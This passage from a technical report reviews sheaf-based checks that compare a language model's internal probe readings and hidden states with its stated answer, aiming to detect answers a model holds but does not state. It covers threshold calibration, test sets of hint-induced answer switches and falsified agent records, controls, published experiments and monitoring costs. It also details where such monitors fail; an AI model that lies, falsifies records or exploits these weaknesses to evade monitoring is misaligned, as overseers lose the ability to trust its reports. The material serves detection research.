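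The threshold for that score depends heavily on how rare conflicts are. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 1% of them are conflicted. A check that detects 90% of conflicts and raises a false alarm on 5% of other answers would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of the 585 flagged answers, 90 (15%) are conflicted. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, with no loss of detection, for at least half of the flags to be correct. Running a second check with the same error rates on the flagged answers would leave about 106 flags, 81 of them real conflicts, but only if the two checks made independent errors. Their errors probably would not be independent if both checks read the same hidden states.

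A high AUROC does not guarantee good performance at such low false alarm rates. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification in the records of AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught only 18.9%.

To set the threshold, the builder should use an ordinary sample of answers, including ones on which the probes are wrong. The filtered cases used for the maps would make normal disagreement look smaller than it is. At a false alarm rate of 1% on 1,000 answers, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. If 1% of the sample is conflicted, those ten could all be real conflicts, and the threshold would be too high to catch most real conflicts. Someone should therefore inspect the highest-scoring answers and remove any real conflicts before the threshold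 is set.

Question difficulty can also shift the scores. Mallen and colleagues warn that a threshold may be hard to choose when the detector has seen only easy truthful answers but has to treat hard truthful answers as normal. Measuring the false alarm rate separately for easy and hard questions would reveal this problem.

### Testing on held-out conflicts

The final test needs cases where the builder knows that the model holds one answer and states another. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a way to make them. The researchers asked a model multiple-choice questions in a neutral setting and kept the ones it answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint that led the model to switch its answer. They removed replies that mentioned an answer key, so that the text would not reveal which answers had changed.

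A detector could still learn to recognise prompts with hints instead of measuring disagreement. The test should therefore include hints that point to the answer the model already gives, since these create no conflict. A good detector would give these cases low scores and give high scores to cases where the hint changed the model's answer.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to reason properly for one set of names and to use a faulty rule for another, then tested many anomaly detectors on them. On some questions the faulty rule gives the right answer, so a detector of wrong answers should do badly at telling the two sets of names apart. Yet for a Mistral model, the Mahalanobis distance on hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.828 on these questions, compared with 0.790 on questions where the replies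 should differ. This detector was apparently responding to the name or to the use of a different rule, not to a false answer.

The detectors' results also varied greatly by subject. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, their average AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.97 on five arithmetic tasks, but 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging whether reviews were positive, even though the model had learned to behave differently on both of these tasks. A builder should test the check on several subjects before relying on it for any of them.

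Von Klinski and colleagues propose another way to remove clues from the prompt. They place a true reply and a false one after the same role-play instruction, so the instruction cannot show which reply is true. This is a good test for a probe that reads the reply, but it doesn't suit a sheaf that includes the logit margin. The margin before the reply would favour the character's answer in both cases, so the true reply could appear to conflict with the output.

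The number of test cases limits how precisely a check's detection and false alarm rates can be measured. If a check detects 90 of 100 held-out conflicts, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Measuring a false alarm rate near 1% takes thousands of ordinary answers.

### Controls for a fair test

A sheaf check could pass this test for reasons that have nothing to do with its structure. These controls use the same questions and readings to test simpler explanations:

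| Control | What to do | What a similar result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | Match each question's internal readings with another question's output, then refit the maps | The maps have not learned how the readings relate |
| Identity maps | Leave every reading unchanged | Fitting the maps adds nothing |
| Random maps | Replace the fitted matrices with random ones of the same size | Any mixture of the data would do |
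| Plain variance | Calculate the spread of the readings | A sheaf is unnecessary |
| Single probe | Compare the best probe directly with the stated answer | Combining readings adds nothing |

The shuffled questions should include both "yes" and "no" answers, because a "yes" to one question will match a "yes" to any other. For a sheaf that compares every pair of single-number readings, the identity maps and the variance give the same ranking, so they count as one control. Random maps make most sense for hidden states. Grant and Wang found that random and identity maps kept most of the benefit of fitted maps in their experiments on paraphrases, so leaving out either control would be hard to justify.

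The best single probe needs its own control. In the logic task, Villuri and colleagues' probe had an overall AUROC of 0.962 when the model saw the full argument. A probe still reached 0.817 when they removed the premises, leaving only the conclusion, which means that much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. If a sheaf score is almost as high without the premises, it too may be detecting implausible statements.

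Changing the maps also requires refitting everything else. Liu (2026), in *Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?*, studied neural networks that learn restriction maps for classifying the nodes of a graph. On a task based on the game Minesweeper, replacing the learned maps in a finished network with identity maps lowered its AUROC by 0.371. But a network trained from scratch with identity maps did better than the original, so the drop shows only that the rest of the first network had adapted to its maps. On a task of labelling the grammatical roles of words, the learned maps beat all seven alternatives by at least 2.87 percentage points, even after retraining. A builder should therefore give each control its own fitted scales and threshold, and repeat the comparison for each new task.

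## Experiments with sheaf measures on transformers

The published experiments with sheaf measures on transformers compare paraphrases, layers, kinds of text or components. None appears to compare any of these with the model's stated answer, so none tests whether a sheaf score can detect answers that a model encodes internally but does not state. They still give some idea of which parts of the method work on real hidden states, and several of the most useful results are negative.

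### What paraphrases have in common

Grant and Wang ran the most extensive study, on nine models with 124 million to 13 billion parameters. Each node holds the hidden state of one sentence, averaged over its tokens, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Each edge joins two paraphrases. All nodes share one restriction map, $P^\top$, which compresses the hidden state to 128 numbers. They chose it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

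Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the two hidden states in pair $i$. The converted difference is $P^\top \Delta_i$, and averaging over all $N$ pairs gives

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (P^\top \Delta_i)(P^\top \Delta_i)^\top = P^\top C P, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i \Delta_i^\top.$$

For any unit vector $w$, $w^\top L w$ is the average squared disagreement between paraphrases along $w$. Suppose the space has only two dimensions, and two pairs of paraphrases differ by (0.1, 2) and (0.1, −2). The average squared disagreement is 0.01 along the first axis and 4 along the second, so the method would keep the first as the direction that paraphrases share. Grant and Wang kept the 20 directions with the least disagreement in the real models.

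The matrix $C$ is the covariance of the differences between paraphrases, a familiar statistic. Grant and Wang prove that their single-layer sheaf reduces to a compressed form of $C$ whenever all nodes share one restriction map. They call the directions with the most disagreement "$H^1$ directions" but acknowledge that the name is only a mnemonic. Their graph of separate pairs has no loops, and its actual $H^1$ is zero.

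One experiment tested whether the agreeing directions carry a sentence's content by using them to look up facts. A program had to match each sentence to the right fact among others of the same kind, such as the capitals of other countries, by finding the closest average hidden state. The directions were fitted on 350 facts and tested on 150 others.

The agreeing directions gave an average accuracy of 81.6% over eight models. This was 17.1 points higher than LEACE, a method that removes from hidden states whatever a linear classifier could use to detect a chosen property. However, LEACE removed only one direction out of hundreds or thousands here, and its accuracy was the same as that of the unprocessed hidden states on all eight models, so the agreeing directions also improved on the unprocessed states by 17.1 points. The improvement ranged from 1.5 points on OLMo-2-7B to 42.2 on GPT-2, the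 smallest model.

The table shows the average accuracy of this and other methods on the same task. All except the full hidden state use 20 directions.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis, using labels for each fact | 83.7% |
| Agreeing directions, fitted restriction map | 81.6% |
| Agreeing directions, identity map | 77.5% |
| Agreeing directions, random map | 74.2% |
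| Full hidden state | 64.5% |
| Random directions | 51.2% |
| Directions with the most overall variation | 30.5% |

The identity map keeps about three-quarters of the improvement over the full hidden state, and random maps keep more than half. Most of the benefit therefore comes from choosing directions in which paraphrases agree, and the fitted map adds a few points. Linear discriminant analysis did slightly better on average when given labels showing which fact each sentence expressed. The sheaf method needs less information, only which sentences are paraphrases.

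The advantage of the agreeing directions also depends on the task. In an easier test, the program had to pick the right fact out of 60 facts of all kinds, and the full hidden state beat the agreeing directions on four of six models. On Mistral-7B, the full hidden state scored 100% and the agreeing directions 80.7%. When Grant and Wang fitted the restriction map to paraphrases from other datasets, average accuracy on the original task fell to between 56% and 60%, below the full hidden state's. A check calibrated on one kind of question will probably lose a similar amount of accuracy on others.

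These figures describe a model's behaviour over hundreds of sentences and do not flag individual answers. Someone could adapt the method by asking a new question in several wordings and measuring how far the hidden states spread along the agreeing directions. A large spread might mean the wording changed how the model interpreted the question. But a model that interpreted every wording correctly and then gave a false answer would show no conflict.

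Detecting that would require adding the stated answer as a node. A "yes" or "no" is not a hidden state, so this node would need its own restriction map, and the reduction to a covariance would no longer hold. Grant and Wang's single-layer results don't show whether a sheaf would be useful in that case.

### Which directions affect the output

A disagreement between hidden states matters more if it involves information that the model uses. Grant and Wang tested whether it does by zeroing the 20 or 64 positions in a hidden state where paraphrases differed most and measuring how much the model's output changed. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of other positions, chosen to vary by similar amounts. Across the nine models, zeroing the first set changed the output 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as zeroing the second.

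The control positions had only 13% to 53% of the total variability of the positions they were matched to, so zeroing them removed less. At the low end of that range, the difference in variability alone could explain some of the smaller ratios.

In a second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, Grant and Wang removed the 20 directions in which paraphrases disagreed most and asked the models to complete factual sentences. Mistral-7B's completions contained the right answer 46.7% of the time before the removal and never afterwards. When random directions with similar variability were removed instead, the figure was 47.0%. Directions that vary with wording evidently carry something the model needs to recall facts, so a check that discarded them as style would lose it.

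The agreeing directions had much less influence. In eight of the nine models, removing them usually changed the prediction of the next word less than removing random directions did. Grant and Wang fitted these directions to news sentences, so they are not exactly the ones that worked well for looking up facts. Still, the result fits the earlier warning that probes can read information that has little effect on the output. This is mildly encouraging for someone looking for concealed answers, since a fact could stay readable in these directions while other directions determined what the model wrote.

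### Loops through the layers

Grant and Wang also stacked the paraphrase graphs from several layers into a grid, with an edge connecting each sentence to itself at the next layer. Two paraphrases at two neighbouring layers form a square. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they fitted one rotation $R$, possibly including a reflection, that best converts the lower layer's readings into the upper layer's.

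Let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be the readings of two paraphrases at the lower layer, and $y_a$ and $y_b$ their readings at the upper layer, all measured from the layer's average. The four edges of the square hold

$$x_b - x_a, \qquad y_b - y_a, \qquad y_a - Rx_a, \qquad y_b - Rx_b.$$

The first two are differences between paraphrases, and the last two are errors in predicting one layer from the other. If we sum them around the square, subtracting those on edges we traverse backwards, we get $(I - R)(x_b - x_a)$.

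Harmonic mass is the share of the total squared edge values that comes from loop sums like this one. Each sum is spread evenly over the sides of its loop, as with the −0.3 on the triangle of pairwise judgements. The mass is zero if every loop adds up to zero. On a two-layer grid, random edge values would give an average mass of 0.25.

Grant and Wang compared harmonic mass with how easily steering disrupts a model. Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. They added a random vector 30% as long as a typical hidden state and counted the completions that still contained the right fact.

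| Model | Harmonic mass, two layers | Completions with the right fact |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.0001 | 39.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 34.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.001 | 36.0% |
| Phi-2 | 0.033 | 27.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.036 | 9.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.079 | 4.2% |

The models with higher mass were more fragile, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (p = 0.014). The two measurements used different datasets, and measuring the mass takes only 30 pairs of paraphrases, so it could be an easy way to screen a model before steering it.

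But six models are very few, and the strength of the result depends on the number of layers. The paper's figures for deeper grids give a correlation of 0.77 with four or eight layers, which is not significant at the usual 5% level, and 0.60 with sixteen. On the sixteen-layer grid, Qwen has the highest mass of the five models tested, although steering disrupts it relatively little. The fragility figures also don't account for how accurate each model was before steering. In a separate test on a sample of the same kind of prompts, GPT-2 got only 15% of the facts right without steering, compared with about 47% for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Part of GPT-2's apparent fragility therefore comes from facts it gets wrong even without steering.

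A more basic problem is that harmonic mass depends on which direction along each axis counts as positive. Suppose each reading is a single number, and two paraphrases have readings of 0.1 and −0.1 at both layers. The best $R$ is 1, and the loop sum and harmonic mass are both zero. Reversing the upper layer's axis changes its readings to −0.1 and 0.1 and $R$ to −1. The prediction errors are still zero, but the loop sum is now −0.4 and the harmonic mass is 0.5. The model hasn't changed, and principal component analysis gives no reason to prefer either direction.

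This happens because the calculation uses $R$ to find the prediction errors but leaves it out when finding loop sums. In a sheaf that used $R$ as the restriction map between layers, the edge values would be exactly $\delta x$, and the harmonic mass would be zero for every model. Grant and Wang acknowledge that the mass depends on their choice of coordinates. They also found the same division into three robust and three fragile models when they used 8, 64 and 128 coordinates on grids of up to eight layers, so the pattern is probably not an accident of one setting. Repeating the calculation with axes reversed at random would show how much of the pattern remains.

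Loops did not help in their other experiments. Requiring all paraphrases of a fact to agree, instead of separate pairs, raised accuracy at looking up facts by 6.5 points. They first joined the paraphrases in a ring, but an open chain with the same number of edges worked about as well, with no significant difference on any of the eight models. This is expected mathematically, because the comparison that closes a ring is redundant.

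The researchers also fitted a separate restriction map for each sentence and followed the conversions around loops of related sentences. If the conversions were compatible, a vector carried around a loop would return to its starting value. The average mismatch was between 2.5 and 3.1 in the four models tested, compared with 4 for random rotations. But when they shuffled which paraphrase belonged to which fact, the mismatch was 0.10 to 0.29 lower, and none of these differences was significant. The loops therefore did not detect inconsistency about particular facts. The mismatch also shrank when they used more tokens per sentence, which suggests that much of it was estimation error.

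The final experiment used small networks, trained on top of frozen models, to judge how similar two sentences were. On GPT-2, the version with neither links between layers nor a penalty for loops had a correlation of 0.668 with human ratings, compared with 0.658 for the full sheaf version. Since the simpler version did as well, there is little reason to start with a graph that has loops when building such a system.

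### Loops through different contexts

The same hidden-state direction may also mean different things in different kinds of text, so a restriction map fitted on one kind could fail on another. Javidnia (2026) measured something related in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, using about 200,000 hidden states from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, taken from encyclopedia articles, web pages and computer code. Javidnia grouped similar states into 128 clusters, gave each cluster its own 32 axes, and connected neighbouring clusters in a graph.

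For hidden states near the border of two clusters, one cluster's coordinates can be converted into the other's with either a rotation fitted to the data or the rotation that best lines up the two sets of axes. Javidnia calls the difference between these rotations shearing. Multiplying these differences around a loop of clusters gives a loop mismatch, which is zero if they cancel out. The paper describes the mismatch as ranging from 0 to 1, but its formula allows values up to about 1.41, and random rotations give values of about 1.

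On Llama, the average loop mismatch was 0.554 and the median shearing was 0.206. Replacing the axes with random ones raised these to 1.002 and 0.644. The average loop mismatch was similar for a Gemma model (0.546) and higher for a Qwen model (0.690). In Llama, the mismatch was highest at layer 4 (0.668) and lowest at layer 12 (0.430), so a check built on hidden states might be easier to calibrate in the middle layers.

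The random axes are a weak control, though, because two random sets of 32 axes in 3,072 dimensions barely overlap, whereas neighbouring clusters in almost any smooth cloud of points would have similar main axes. A stronger control would run the same analysis on artificial data with the same overall shape as the real hidden states. Some of the mismatch also comes from poorly determined rotations. As Javidnia removed the least reliable edges, the average mismatch fell from 0.554 to 0.456, although the number of loops also dropped from 84 to 17.

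A test of stability under resampling gives a shearing of about 0.70 for a single edge. This is hard to reconcile with the main analysis, where the highest value reported for any edge is 0.37.

The paper's other main measurement concerns superposition, the idea that models represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Javidnia proved a lower limit on the resulting interference and found that this limit was above zero for 35 of 40 clusters. No cluster violated the limit, but the proof guarantees this, so the result is a check on the code and not evidence about the model. An index of crowding within each cluster had a correlation of 0.634 with measured interference in Llama, but 0.026 in Qwen and −0.080 in Gemma, so it did not work as a general predictor.

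Javidnia lists tests on practical tasks as future work. The most relevant one here would be to fit a probe or restriction map on one cluster, apply it to others, and see whether its errors grow with the shearing along the path between clusters. If they did, a builder could use shearing to detect when a check was being applied outside the range where its maps hold.

### Comparing the components of a circuit

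*Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* (Krasnovsky, 2025) is the closest of these works to a detector because it proposes a score for individual answers. The score applies to a circuit, a set of attention and perceptron components that researchers believe carries out a particular task. Krasnovsky hypothesizes that a circuit's components are more consistent with each other when the model's answer is correct than when it is made up.

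Each node $v$ holds the component's output, $a_v$. The restriction map along an edge from $u$ to $v$ is the Jacobian $J_{uv}$, a matrix that describes how much $v$'s output changes when $u$'s output changes slightly. The inconsistency of the circuit is

$$C = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{u \to v} \lVert J_{uv}a_u - a_v \rVert^2}}{\varepsilon + \sqrt{\sum_{u \to v} \left(\lVert a_u \rVert^2 + \lVert a_v \rVert^2\right)}},$$

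where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The numerator is the square root of the disagreement energy, and the denominator adjusts for the size of the outputs.

The formula fails when a component has several inputs, as most components in a transformer do. Suppose a node adds two inputs, 3 and 4, and holds 7. The formula compares each input with the total separately, so the error is 4 on the first edge and 3 on the second. The inconsistency is $5/\sqrt{123}$, or about 0.45, even though the node added correctly.

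The same flaw affects the only experiment in the paper, a simulation of six nodes in which two nodes have two inputs each. The published code adds the two inputs to get each node's value, then compares each input separately with the sum. A rough calculation from the code's settings gives an inconsistency of about 0.4 with no noise. The score gets worse as noise increases, but the simulation makes the circuit's two branches less alike at the same time, so the trend gives little evidence of how the score would behave in a language model.

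A second flaw appears even with one input. The formula multiplies the Jacobian by the whole input, but a Jacobian describes the effect of a small change. For example, if a component adds 5 to its input, an input of 3 produces 8. The Jacobian is 1, so the formula predicts 3 and gives an error of 5.

Adding up all the inputs and any constant before comparing would fix both flaws. But if the circuit included every input, exact maps would leave no error for any answer, the same problem noted earlier for maps taken from the model itself. If the circuit omitted some inputs, the score would measure how much influence came from outside it. That could help researchers judge whether they had found all the important components, but it wouldn't show whether the model knows another answer.

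The final score divides a second quantity, emergence, by $1 + C$. Emergence is meant to measure how much more information passes through the whole circuit than through its parts, and negative values count as zero. Another problem is that the score can be zero for components in a row. If two such components each double their input and $\alpha = 1$, as the paper suggests, the whole circuit scores $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 4^2) = 1.42$ and each part scores $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 2^2) = 0.80$. The parts add up to more than the whole, so emergence and the final score are both zero. The same is true of any two single-number components in a row, because $(1 + a^2)(1 + b^2)$ is never less than $1 + a^2b^2$. This doesn't happen in the simulation because each of its two branches counts as one part, whereas the written formula adds up every node.

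Krasnovsky leaves validation on language models to later work and proposes comparing questions that have checkable answers with prompts designed to cause errors. No one appears to have run such a test, which would first need a corrected formula.

### Disagreement between texts and within images

The earliest proposal to combine sheaves with large language models, *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024), used them to detect inconsistency in texts. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman asked two versions of ChatGPT to rate the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10, repeating each request 100 times. Robinson is the mathematician who developed the consistency radius.

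GPT-4 usually gave reasonable consistency ratings. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave a rating of 0 to the pair of claims that evolution has been conclusively demonstrated and that the Earth is flat, with the explanation that science supports the first and rejects the second. But the two claims could logically both be true, so the rating reflected how likely the claims were to be true instead of whether they were consistent.

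A harder example used three claims: the Earth is flat, the Earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three, so a check that looked only at pairs and rated each one correctly would find no conflict. GPT-4 sometimes gave the first and third claims a middling consistency rating because together they imply a red sky. That rating hinted at the conflict, but it was too low for a consistent pair.

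A sheaf can represent this kind of conflict if each claim's node lists the combinations of facts that the claim allows. The three lists have no combination in common, so there is no global section. Huntsman and colleagues outline such a method for laws, court decisions and social media but do not test it. They also suggest contrast-consistent search, the label-free probe of hidden states, as another way to judge whether two claims are consistent. The experiment itself used only the models' written ratings, so it could not detect anything the models left unstated.

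Other work is further from a working detector. *WavePhaseNet* (2026) proposes training a transformer with a penalty for disagreement between overlapping stretches of text, which would change the model instead of checking its answers. *Sheaves as a Framework for Understanding and Interpreting Model Fit* (2021) used measures of inconsistency to look for biases inside an image classifier that was not a transformer.

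A medical study comes closer to the missing experiment because it scores individual items against known answers. In *Aligning Cellular Sheaves with Classifier Attention for Interpretable Weakly-Supervised Pathology Localization*, Lalwani, Bhat and Shah (2026) looked for tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes. They divided each image into small patches, described each patch with a pretrained vision transformer, and connected each patch to its eight nearest neighbours. A patch's score was the size of its entry in $Lx$, which measures how strongly the patch disagrees with its neighbours.

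The result depended almost entirely on what the researchers trained the sheaf to treat as agreement. When they trained it to make similar-looking patches agree, the disagreement score mostly followed tissue texture and was only slightly better than chance at finding tumour patches, with an AUROC of 0.575. They then used a classifier that weights each patch by its importance for the diagnosis, and trained the sheaf to make neighbouring patches agree when their weights were similar and disagree when the weights were far apart. The AUROC rose to 0.940.

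The classifier's own weights scored 0.717 without the sheaf and 0.953 when the two were trained together. When Lalwani and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and trained only the sheaf, the disagreement score reached just 0.727. Most of the benefit therefore came from changing the shared description of the patches during training, and the experiment does not show that the sheaf found tumours better than the classifier could. The main results also come from a single training run, with no comparison against a simpler penalty on the same pairs of patches.

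Designers of a consistency check for language models face a similar choice about what counts as agreement. A sheaf trained to make hidden states agree whenever the model's outputs agreed could learn to track the stated answer. If it did, it would miss lies, as Jayabahu's probe did when trained only on truthful conversations.

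## What the check costs to run

A sheaf check that compares a few probes with the stated answer adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model. Most of the expense comes from running the model again on extra prompts and from paying people to build the check and review its alarms. The estimates in this section are for a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

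### Scoring one answer

A forward pass is one run of text through all of a model's layers. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a study of safety monitoring, estimates that a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one of which is a multiplication. The example model therefore does about 7 billion multiplications per token. A linear probe does 4,096 on one hidden state, so three probes do about 12,000, less than two millionths of what the model does for one token. Comparing the probes' readings takes a few more.

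Comparing hidden states takes more computation. Compressing one hidden state to 128 numbers takes 4,096 × 128 multiplications. Doing this for all 32 layers takes about 17 million, or 0.24% of a forward pass for one token. If each edge has its own 128 × 128 restriction map, comparing all 496 pairs of layers takes another 8 million multiplications.

Without the compression, each map between two hidden states would have 4,096 × 4,096 weights. Comparing only neighbouring layers would then take 520 million multiplications, about 7% of the forward pass. Comparing all 496 pairs of layers would take 8.3 billion, more than the forward pass.

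The logit lens can require a lot of compute for a similar reason. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, applying the whole output matrix at every layer would take about 60% as much compute as a forward pass. A yes/no check needs only the difference between two rows of that matrix, so it takes the same compute as a probe.

Other detectors reportedly need similarly little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect misuse better than language-model classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) reports that a small network that scores each step of a model's reasoning adds less than a millionth to the computation for that step.

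### Getting the hidden states out

Counting multiplications leaves out the time needed to copy hidden states out of the model while it runs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured this time on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose forward pass took about 26 milliseconds. Copying one layer's hidden states caused no measurable delay for a single request and slowed a batch of eight by 0.067%. These figures don't include the time needed to run a probe on the copied states.

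Capturing many layers takes more care. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that copies data out in the background. It slowed offline batch processing by 0.4–6.8% and live requests by about 6% on average. Existing tools with similar features added 2 to 15 times as much delay.

Storage can become a problem if the builder saves everything. The figures in the table are for answers of 1,000 tokens, with hidden states stored as 16-bit numbers and probe readings as 32-bit numbers.

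| What the builder saves | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at every layer and token | 262 MB | 2.6 TB |
| Hidden states at every layer for one token | 262 KB | 2.6 GB |
| Three probe readings | 12 bytes | 120 KB |

The first row is realistic for research. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports about 3 TB of saved data, mostly hidden states and related measurements. Saving hidden states slowed generation substantially, and the local runs took weeks to months. A deployed check can compute its readings immediately and then discard the hidden states.

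It also matters whether the model has to wait for the check. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can run a probe either before the next token or in the background. If the model waits, the delay grows with the number of layers and tokens checked. If copying and scoring one hidden state took 0.1 milliseconds, checking three layers would add about 1% to a 26-millisecond step, and checking 32 would add about 12%. On vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, waiting for one probe can also delay every other request in the batch. A check that includes the stated answer in its sheaf can't finish until the model has produced that answer, so it makes more sense to run the probes in the background and hold back only the finished reply until the check is done.

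### Matrices for the whole sheaf

A program can compute the disagreement energy without building the sheaf Laplacian, by taking one edge at a time and adding its squared difference to a running total. *Stable Unsupervised Continual Chunking with Sheaf SyncMap* (2026) uses this approach in a learning algorithm with 600 variables and 179,700 edges. The algorithm also solves equations involving the Laplacian without building it, by passing over the edges up to 50 times per solution.

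Cohomology offers no such shortcut, because it requires the rank of the whole coboundary matrix. Finding $\lambda$, the smallest positive eigenvalue, similarly requires working with the whole Laplacian. The size of that matrix depends on how many numbers each node holds:

| Numbers per node, 32 nodes | Rows in the Laplacian | Memory, 32-bit numbers | Rough time for all eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
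| 1 (a probe reading) | 32 | 4 KB | Well under a second |
| 128 (a compressed hidden state) | 4,096 | 67 MB | 9 seconds |
| 4,096 (a full hidden state) | 131,072 | 69 GB | 3 days |

The times are extrapolated from *PETLS* (Jones and Wei, 2026), which describes a software package for related matrices. On a single processor core, all but one of the methods Jones and Wei tested took a second or less for a matrix with about 2,000 rows. The running time of standard methods grows with the cube of the number of rows, so a matrix with twice as many rows takes about eight times as long.

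The memory figures assume that the program stores every entry, including zeros. If the sheaf compares only neighbouring layers, most of the largest matrix is zero, and the nonzero entries take 6.3 GB. If every edge uses the identity map, the eigenvalues are those of the ordinary 32-row graph Laplacian, repeated, so the program doesn't need the large matrix.

Finding only the smallest eigenvalues can be slower than finding all of them. Jones and Wei found that methods designed for this often failed when a matrix had many zero eigenvalues, as happens when a sheaf has many global sections. Their software currently handles only sheaves with one number per node and edge, so it could be used to check probe readings but not hidden states.

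Robinson makes a similar distinction for sensor networks, where combining readings is computationally straightforward but computing cohomology can need significant resources. In a language model check, the maps stay the same from one answer to the next, so the builder can compute the cohomology and $\lambda$ once for each design. Even a three-day calculation would not add to the computation needed for each answer.

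### Running the model again

Comparing answers to ten rewordings of a question takes about ten extra forward passes, which require far more computation than the whole scoring step. For a 50-token question, the ten passes take about 3.5 trillion multiplications, while three probes take about 12,000. If the model also reasons at length before each answer, each rewording takes as much computation as a full reply.

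Asking a yes/no question about a reply the model has already written takes much less computation than starting again. Serving software normally keeps the attention results for earlier tokens, so the model processes only the new question. After a conversation of 1,000 tokens, a 20-token question adds about 2% to the computation, and ten separate versions of it add about 20%. But the earlier reply is still in the model's context and may bias the answers toward agreeing with it, so they provide less independent evidence than answers produced by starting again.

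People who use a model through a website or API usually can't read its hidden states. They could feed its replies into an open model and probe that instead, as *When Do Model Internals Help?* did with a 32-billion-parameter model. Running a model of that size over text from a 7-billion-parameter model takes more than four times as much computation as the original forward passes. The hidden states also belong to the second model, so they can't directly show what the first model represented internally.

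The Jacobian-based score, which compares the components of a circuit, takes several times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* calls it "single-pass" because the model runs only once, but computing the Jacobians takes extra work. The paper estimates the total at the equivalent of 2 to 6 forward passes in a fast, approximate mode and 5 to 15 in an exact mode, but it did not measure either mode on a language model.

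The estimates depend on the circuit being small. In the fast mode, the paper allows for 50 to 200 derivative calculations, so each one must take only 3–4% of the compute of a forward pass. Calculating the full Jacobian of a component with 4,096 inputs takes up to 4,096 of these calculations, which at the same rate would equal more than 100 forward passes. The exact mode is therefore practical only for much smaller components. The Jacobians also change with every input, so anything calculated from them, including $\lambda$, must be recalculated for each answer.

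Harmonic mass, the proposed measure of how easily steering disrupts a model, requires much less computation because it is measured for a model as a whole rather than for each answer. Grant and Wang used 30 pairs of paraphrases, which took 60 forward passes, one per sentence. Testing fragility directly took 1,000 completions per model. Their main method needs about 200 pairs to fit the restriction map, after which building the sheaf takes less than a minute. They note that extracting the hidden states generally requires far more computation.

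### Finding the groups that agree

The number of groups that the consistency filtration lists at one tolerance can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. *Distribution-Free Models of Social Networks* (2020) gives the worst case for $n$ nodes as $3^{n/3}$ groups, a result from 1965. With 33 nodes, one for each of 32 layers and one for the stated answer, the worst case is $3^{11}$, or 177,147 groups.

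The count reaches that number only in the unusual case where the nodes form 11 trios, with the members of each trio disagreeing with each other but agreeing with every node outside it. Each way of choosing one member from every trio then gives a different group.

Single readings on a common scale can't form this pattern. In a sorted list of 33 probabilities, every group within a given tolerance is an unbroken run, so there are at most 33 largest groups. The list has only 528 pairwise differences, so the groups can change at no more than 528 tolerances. The pattern could arise with vectors or with different maps on different edges, but known methods take modest work per group, and a computer could list all 177,147 groups in seconds.

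Leaving out edges can make the list longer. *Maximal Sections of Sheaves of Data over an Abstract Simplicial Complex* (Praggastis, 2016) gives a procedure that starts with all the sensors in one group and, whenever a comparison fails, splits the group into smaller ones, each missing one of the sensors involved. Two sensors with no comparison between them can therefore stay in the same group. In a chain of 33 nodes where every neighbouring pair disagrees, this procedure produces 10,252 largest groups, most of them mixtures of layers that the check never compared.

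A builder could instead require every pair in a group to have been compared and found to agree. The list of groups is then short when few pairs agree. *Listing All Maximal Cliques in Sparse Graphs in Near-optimal Time* (2010) proves that the time to list them grows as $dn3^{d/3}$, where $n$ is the number of items in the graph and $d$ measures how dense its most tightly connected part is. For a chain, $d$ is 1, so the exponential term hardly matters. To check only whether the stated answer differs from the probes, the program can use the pairwise differences and skip the list.

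### People's time

Someone has to decide what agreement means for every comparison. Praggastis's method assumes that a person supplies a rule for each one, and Jones and Wei's software requires the user to write the restriction maps. With 33 nodes, that could mean 528 decisions. Fitting the maps automatically saves some of this work, but someone still has to choose the data and check the results. Robinson described building such models in practice as "still very much an art".

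The builder has to repeat much of the work when the model changes, because new weights produce different hidden states. Grant and Wang warn that their restriction map depends on the model's architecture. The builder can reuse questions with known answers, but must check again which ones the new model answers correctly. The builder then has to refit the probes, maps and threshold, and test the check on new examples of outputs that contradict the model's knowledge.

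Most of the computation in an update goes to running the new model on those questions. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), which studies how to transfer probes between models, found that generating text took the most computation and fitting the probes took comparatively little. The researchers generated text once for each model and dataset, then reused the saved hidden states for most of their experiments.

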